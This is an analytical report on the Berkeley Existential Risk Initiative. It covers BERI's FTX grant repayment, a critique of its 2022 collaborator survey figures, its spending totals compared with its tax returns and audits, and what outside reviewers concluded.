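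By the time BERI announced its settlement, a lawyer for FTX had told a Delaware court that customers and creditors would probably get all their money back, as Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reported six days before Cooper's post. The news only partly weakened the argument that victims needed the charities' money, because the repayment plan valued customers' holdings at the date of the bankruptcy filing, so they would miss out on any later rise in cryptocurrency prices. ARC returned its grant in 2024 anyway, minus legal and administrative expenses.

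The charity evaluator GiveWell reached a different kind of deal in May 2024, over a $1.5 million grant it had passed on to other charities two years earlier. GiveWell and the fund that had made the grant each agreed to repay half, less costs. In return, the charities that had received the money were protected from any claim. GiveWell had to pay its share, $625,000, from its unrestricted funds.

BERI would have had to do the same if it had already spent its grant, because it normally can't use money earmarked for one research group to settle a claim over another. A $100,000 repayment would be more than Open Philanthropy's grant to expand BERI's 2024 cohort of university groups.

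## How the reports measure BERI's work

How useful BERI is depends on what would have happened without its help (the counterfactual). For example, a group that gets a laptop through BERI might have got the same laptop from its university a month later. In January 2022 BERI asked the people it helps about this, and their answers are the most direct evidence it has published.

### The collaborator survey

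BERI sent the survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of the 14 university groups it then supported. It deliberately favoured people it had helped recently. Of the 58, 47 had received help in 2021, and the rest had worked with BERI particularly closely before then. Twenty-eight people (48%) replied, all anonymously.

Each respondent estimated percentages of their own projects, and BERI averaged the estimates.

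| Projects that received BERI's help | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Would probably not have happened without BERI | 35% |
| Would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time or effort | 54% |
| Became slower or more difficult because of BERI | 1% |

The 11% not covered by the first two rows presumably represents projects that would have gone much the same without BERI. BERI dropped the word "probably" from the first question in its summary, so its headline claim is slightly stronger than what people were asked to estimate.

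BERI also published ten comments about what people liked and four about what they disliked, after removing identifying details. It left out another comment that it could not anonymise. Most of the praise was for BERI's speed and for how little administration it left to researchers. One respondent said the processes BERI simplifies would otherwise be "incredibly painful or impossible", and another doubted that they could have set up their organisation without BERI.

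Only two of the four dislikes are really complaints. One person found BERI's advice "generally 90% good" but sometimes wished they had followed their own intuition. The other complaint came from the researcher who lost BERI's help after leaving an eligible organisation. Of the remaining two respondents, one wanted more of BERI and one couldn't think of anything they disliked.

### How far to trust the percentages

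The 1% is based on 23 answers, because five people skipped the question. Twenty-two people answered zero and one answered 20%, which gives a mean of 0.9%. Even if the other five had all answered 20%, the mean would be only about 4%, so BERI probably hindered very few of the respondents' projects.

The 35% figure is less reliable. BERI warns that its averages treat every respondent as having the same number of projects, although some had more than others. Suppose one person had a single project and answered 100%, while another had nine and answered 0%. The average answer is 50%, but only one project in ten depended on BERI. If their answers were swapped, the average would still be 50%, but the true share would be 90%. The average can therefore be too high or too low, and BERI did not publish the project counts needed to correct it. A "project" could also be almost any size, from a software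 subscription to a new organisation.

Thirty of the 58 people surveyed did not reply. If they had all answered 0% to the first question, the average for all 58 would be 17%, and if they had all answered 100%, it would be 69%. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who got little from BERI had less reason to fill in its survey, so the true average is more likely to be below the respondents' 35% than above it. If the non-respondents had averaged half that, the overall average would be 26%. The choice of recipients probably raised the figure too, since the list left out most people who had tried BERI before 2021 and then stopped using it.

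Respondents also had to guess what would have happened without BERI. A researcher who sent a purchase straight to BERI doesn't know how long the university would have taken, though they know its purchasing office better than an outsider does. Respondents had a reason to answer favourably too, because they were getting free services and BERI needs evidence to show its funders. Anonymity makes criticising BERI safer but doesn't remove the wish to help a friendly organisation. BERI later used the results as advertising by pointing applicants to them in *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*.

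The 54% is more believable than the 35%. Researchers see for themselves that university administration is slow, but to say that a project would not have happened without BERI, they have to guess whether another funder or helper would have turned up. It seems fair to conclude that BERI saved most of its respondents time and that some of their projects would not exist without it, but the exact share deserves little weight.

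Even if the 35% is accurate, it does not measure BERI's effect on existential risk. A project that exists only because of BERI might make no one safer, and might matter less than one that BERI sped up by a month. The survey has no question about the value of the research, and none of the published comments describes a research result.

### Predictions and goals

For 2024, BERI (2024) published goals alongside its predictions. If a charity predicts that it will take on five new groups and it does, the prediction was accurate, even if five is a disappointing number. If the charity had also set a goal of ten, donors would know what it thought it ought to achieve and could ask why it fell short.

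The goals and predictions are useful only if someone goes back to check them. As far as is known, BERI published no annual report for 2024, and it posted nothing on its blog for nearly two years, so it very likely gave no public account of how the 2024 goals turned out until 2026 at the earliest. Its transparency page has no separate scorecard for the predictions in the 2020 and 2021 reports, so any scoring of those would have to be in the annual reports themselves.

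One of BERI's plans can be compared with its tax returns. In late 2021, BERI planned to spend around $2 million in 2022, according to a reviewer who collected budgets from AI safety charities. It spent $3.4 million, about 70% more. In the first half of 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended more than $1 million for CHAI's computing cluster and another $1 million for MATS, so the higher spending was hardly a sign of bad management. BERI's activity depends so much on what funders offer that forecasting it partly means predicting their decisions.

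### Three totals that do not form a series

BERI's running totals rise from over $1 million in sawyer's May 2020 call to over $6 million in July 2023 and more than $33 million on its 2026 homepage. If these totals measured the same thing, BERI would have provided some $27 million of help to universities within three years of July 2023.

The totals measure different things. The first two cover administrative and operational support to university groups. The last covers "program spending" since 2017, which is everything BERI has spent on its charitable purposes, including Tallinn's grants to other charities and the whole cost of running MATS.

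BERI's tax returns make it possible to check the larger figure. Civic Intelligence, a database of charity filings, gives these amounts for each year.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8,278,780 | $668,662 |
| 2018 | $1,668,068 | $3,839,522 |
| 2019 | $860,570 | $3,505,219 |
| 2020 | $1,951,993 | $2,804,516 |
| 2021 | $2,796,484 | $2,449,349 |
| 2022 | $6,862,246 | $3,434,694 |
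| 2023 | $7,268,852 | $6,952,488 |
| 2024 | $5,758,271 | $7,565,461 |

BERI's spending totalled $31.2 million by the end of 2024. That includes management costs, which were more than $1.1 million in the last two years alone, so programme spending was at most about $30 million. To pass $33 million, BERI would have needed to spend about $3 million more in 2025 and early 2026. It spent $7.1 million on programmes in 2024, so the claim on the homepage is easy to believe and may be a little out of date.

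Much of the difference between the two measures comes from the early years. BERI had spent $8 million by the end of 2019, but its support for university groups had only just passed $1 million by May 2020. Intellispect, another database of filings, lists 18 grants from BERI between 2018 and 2022, totaling $5.9 million.

MATS accounts for much of the rest. BERI divided its programme spending into three parts in its last two returns.

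| Programme | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $3,722,621 | $3,219,325 |
| Main university collaborations | $2,262,810 | $3,732,201 |
| Trial university collaborations | $220,664 | $196,602 |

In 2023, BERI spent more on one training programme than on all its university groups. If half of that year's university spending came after the July total, BERI had provided roughly $11 million of support to university groups by the end of 2024, about a third of the figure on its homepage. The estimate is rough because BERI may have included the first MATS cohorts in the $6 million, since MATS began as a Stanford collaboration.

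Trials are as cheap as Open Philanthropy's $70,000 grant for the 2024 cohort suggested. The grant equals more than a third of BERI's spending on trials that year. The $3.2 million BERI spent on MATS in 2024 is more surprising, because MATS became independent at the start of that year. About half was grants, mostly the money BERI handed over to the new charity. The other $1.6 million was direct spending, so BERI probably kept paying the bills for a cohort already under way.

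### Audits and tax returns

BERI's managers supply the figures in the returns, but other people check them. An outside accounting firm prepared the 2023 return, the executive director reviewed it, and each board member then had to approve it. Spending in the 2023 and 2024 returns matches the audited accounts to the dollar. The yearly figures are also consistent, since income minus spending from 2017 to 2024 leaves $4.2 million, within $100,000 of the net assets BERI reported at the end of that period.

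In January 2026, BERI's transparency page had audited statements only for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023. For 2019, an accountant had reviewed the accounts but not audited them. A review involves asking questions and looking for oddities, with much less testing of the records than an audit. The page had no statement for 2018, when BERI spent more than in any other year before 2023, mostly by giving away other people's money. BERI has no annual report for 2018 either, so that year's tax return is unusually important.

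The returns also contain facts that are hard to find elsewhere. The 2022 return, for example, records the end of BERI's old grants programme. BERI finished paying the last individual grants, closed the BERI Support Fund and gave the remaining money to other organisations running similar programmes. That money probably made up the two grants BERI gave to US organisations that year, $70,125 for Lightcone Infrastructure and $20,996 for Survival and Flourishing.

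BERI's 2023 tax return records $389,745 as a "return of grant funds". The return does not name the donor, and the sum could include refunds to others. But BERI announced in February 2024 that it had repaid FTX, so most of the money probably went to the FTX settlement. If so, BERI repaid far more than the $100,000 that the EA Forum's entry lists as received from the Future Fund by July 2022, and it must have received more before FTX collapsed that November.

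The refund also inflates BERI's reported overheads. Management made up almost 11% of spending in 2023, but more than half of that was the refund. Without it, the share was about 5%, much as in 2024. Even the 5% figure is a poor measure of efficiency, because administration is the service BERI provides. When BERI pays a research group's invoice, the cost of that work counts as programme spending, while a university would count it as overhead.

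BERI does not charge university groups for its services, yet it reported $279,826 of income from "program services" in 2023 and $673,250 in 2024, after none in 2022. The returns do not show who paid. Fiscally sponsored projects are the most likely source, since sponsors commonly charge them a fee.

An audit can confirm that BERI spent $1.6 million on travel in 2023, its largest type of cost after staff pay and benefits, but not whether the trips were worth taking. The closest thing to a check on results in the returns is BERI's description of how it follows up on grants. Recipients sign an agreement before they get the money, and BERI later reviews their report on how they used it. This guards against misuse, but avoiding misuse is a much lower standard than doing good research.

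### What outsiders have concluded

Charity-rating sites add little information about BERI's work. Charity Navigator gives BERI full marks on seven points of governance and disclosure, including having an audit committee, keeping a policy on records and making no loans to officers. Civic Intelligence ranks BERI's "top officer pay" for 2024 above that of 80% of similar charities, but that figure is the $231,045 earned by Anthony Barrett, a senior policy analyst. Elizabeth Cooper, by then executive director, earned $129,655.

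Funders have presumably judged BERI's work for themselves. Open Philanthropy gave BERI many grants, which suggests that it was satisfied with the service, but it explained most of them by pointing to the research group that would benefit.

The reviewer who collected the 2022 budget figure examined BERI more closely than the rating sites did. Each December from 2016 to 2021, this reviewer compared AI safety organisations for donors, mainly by reading their papers and weighing them against their budgets. This method suits BERI badly because BERI exists to help other people write papers, so the reviewer judged it on its strategy. In 2020 the reviewer thought BERI very promising because it could strengthen academic research while keeping it focused on existential risk in a way that direct grants to universities might not. The one worry was that BERI was close to a one-man operation, run by someone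 they hardly knew, but the reviewer still expected to donate. A year later, BERI would probably have been the reviewer's second choice, behind the Long-Term Future Fund.

The reviewer's opinion is favourable and well informed, but not fully independent. The reviewer showed BERI a draft both times, and in 2020 gave special thanks to Jess Riedel for comments. Riedel is listed as BERI's treasurer in its returns from 2022 on. In 2021 the reviewer told readers to assume a conflict of interest with every organisation covered and not to treat the choice as a recommendation.

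The 2021 review also noted that BERI rarely refuses a request from a group it has accepted, so anyone who doubts the value of those groups should not expect BERI to filter the groups' projects. To judge BERI, a donor would have to judge the research of everyone it supports. Even listing that research would be difficult, because BERI was relaxed about credit and the papers it helped with do not always acknowledge it.
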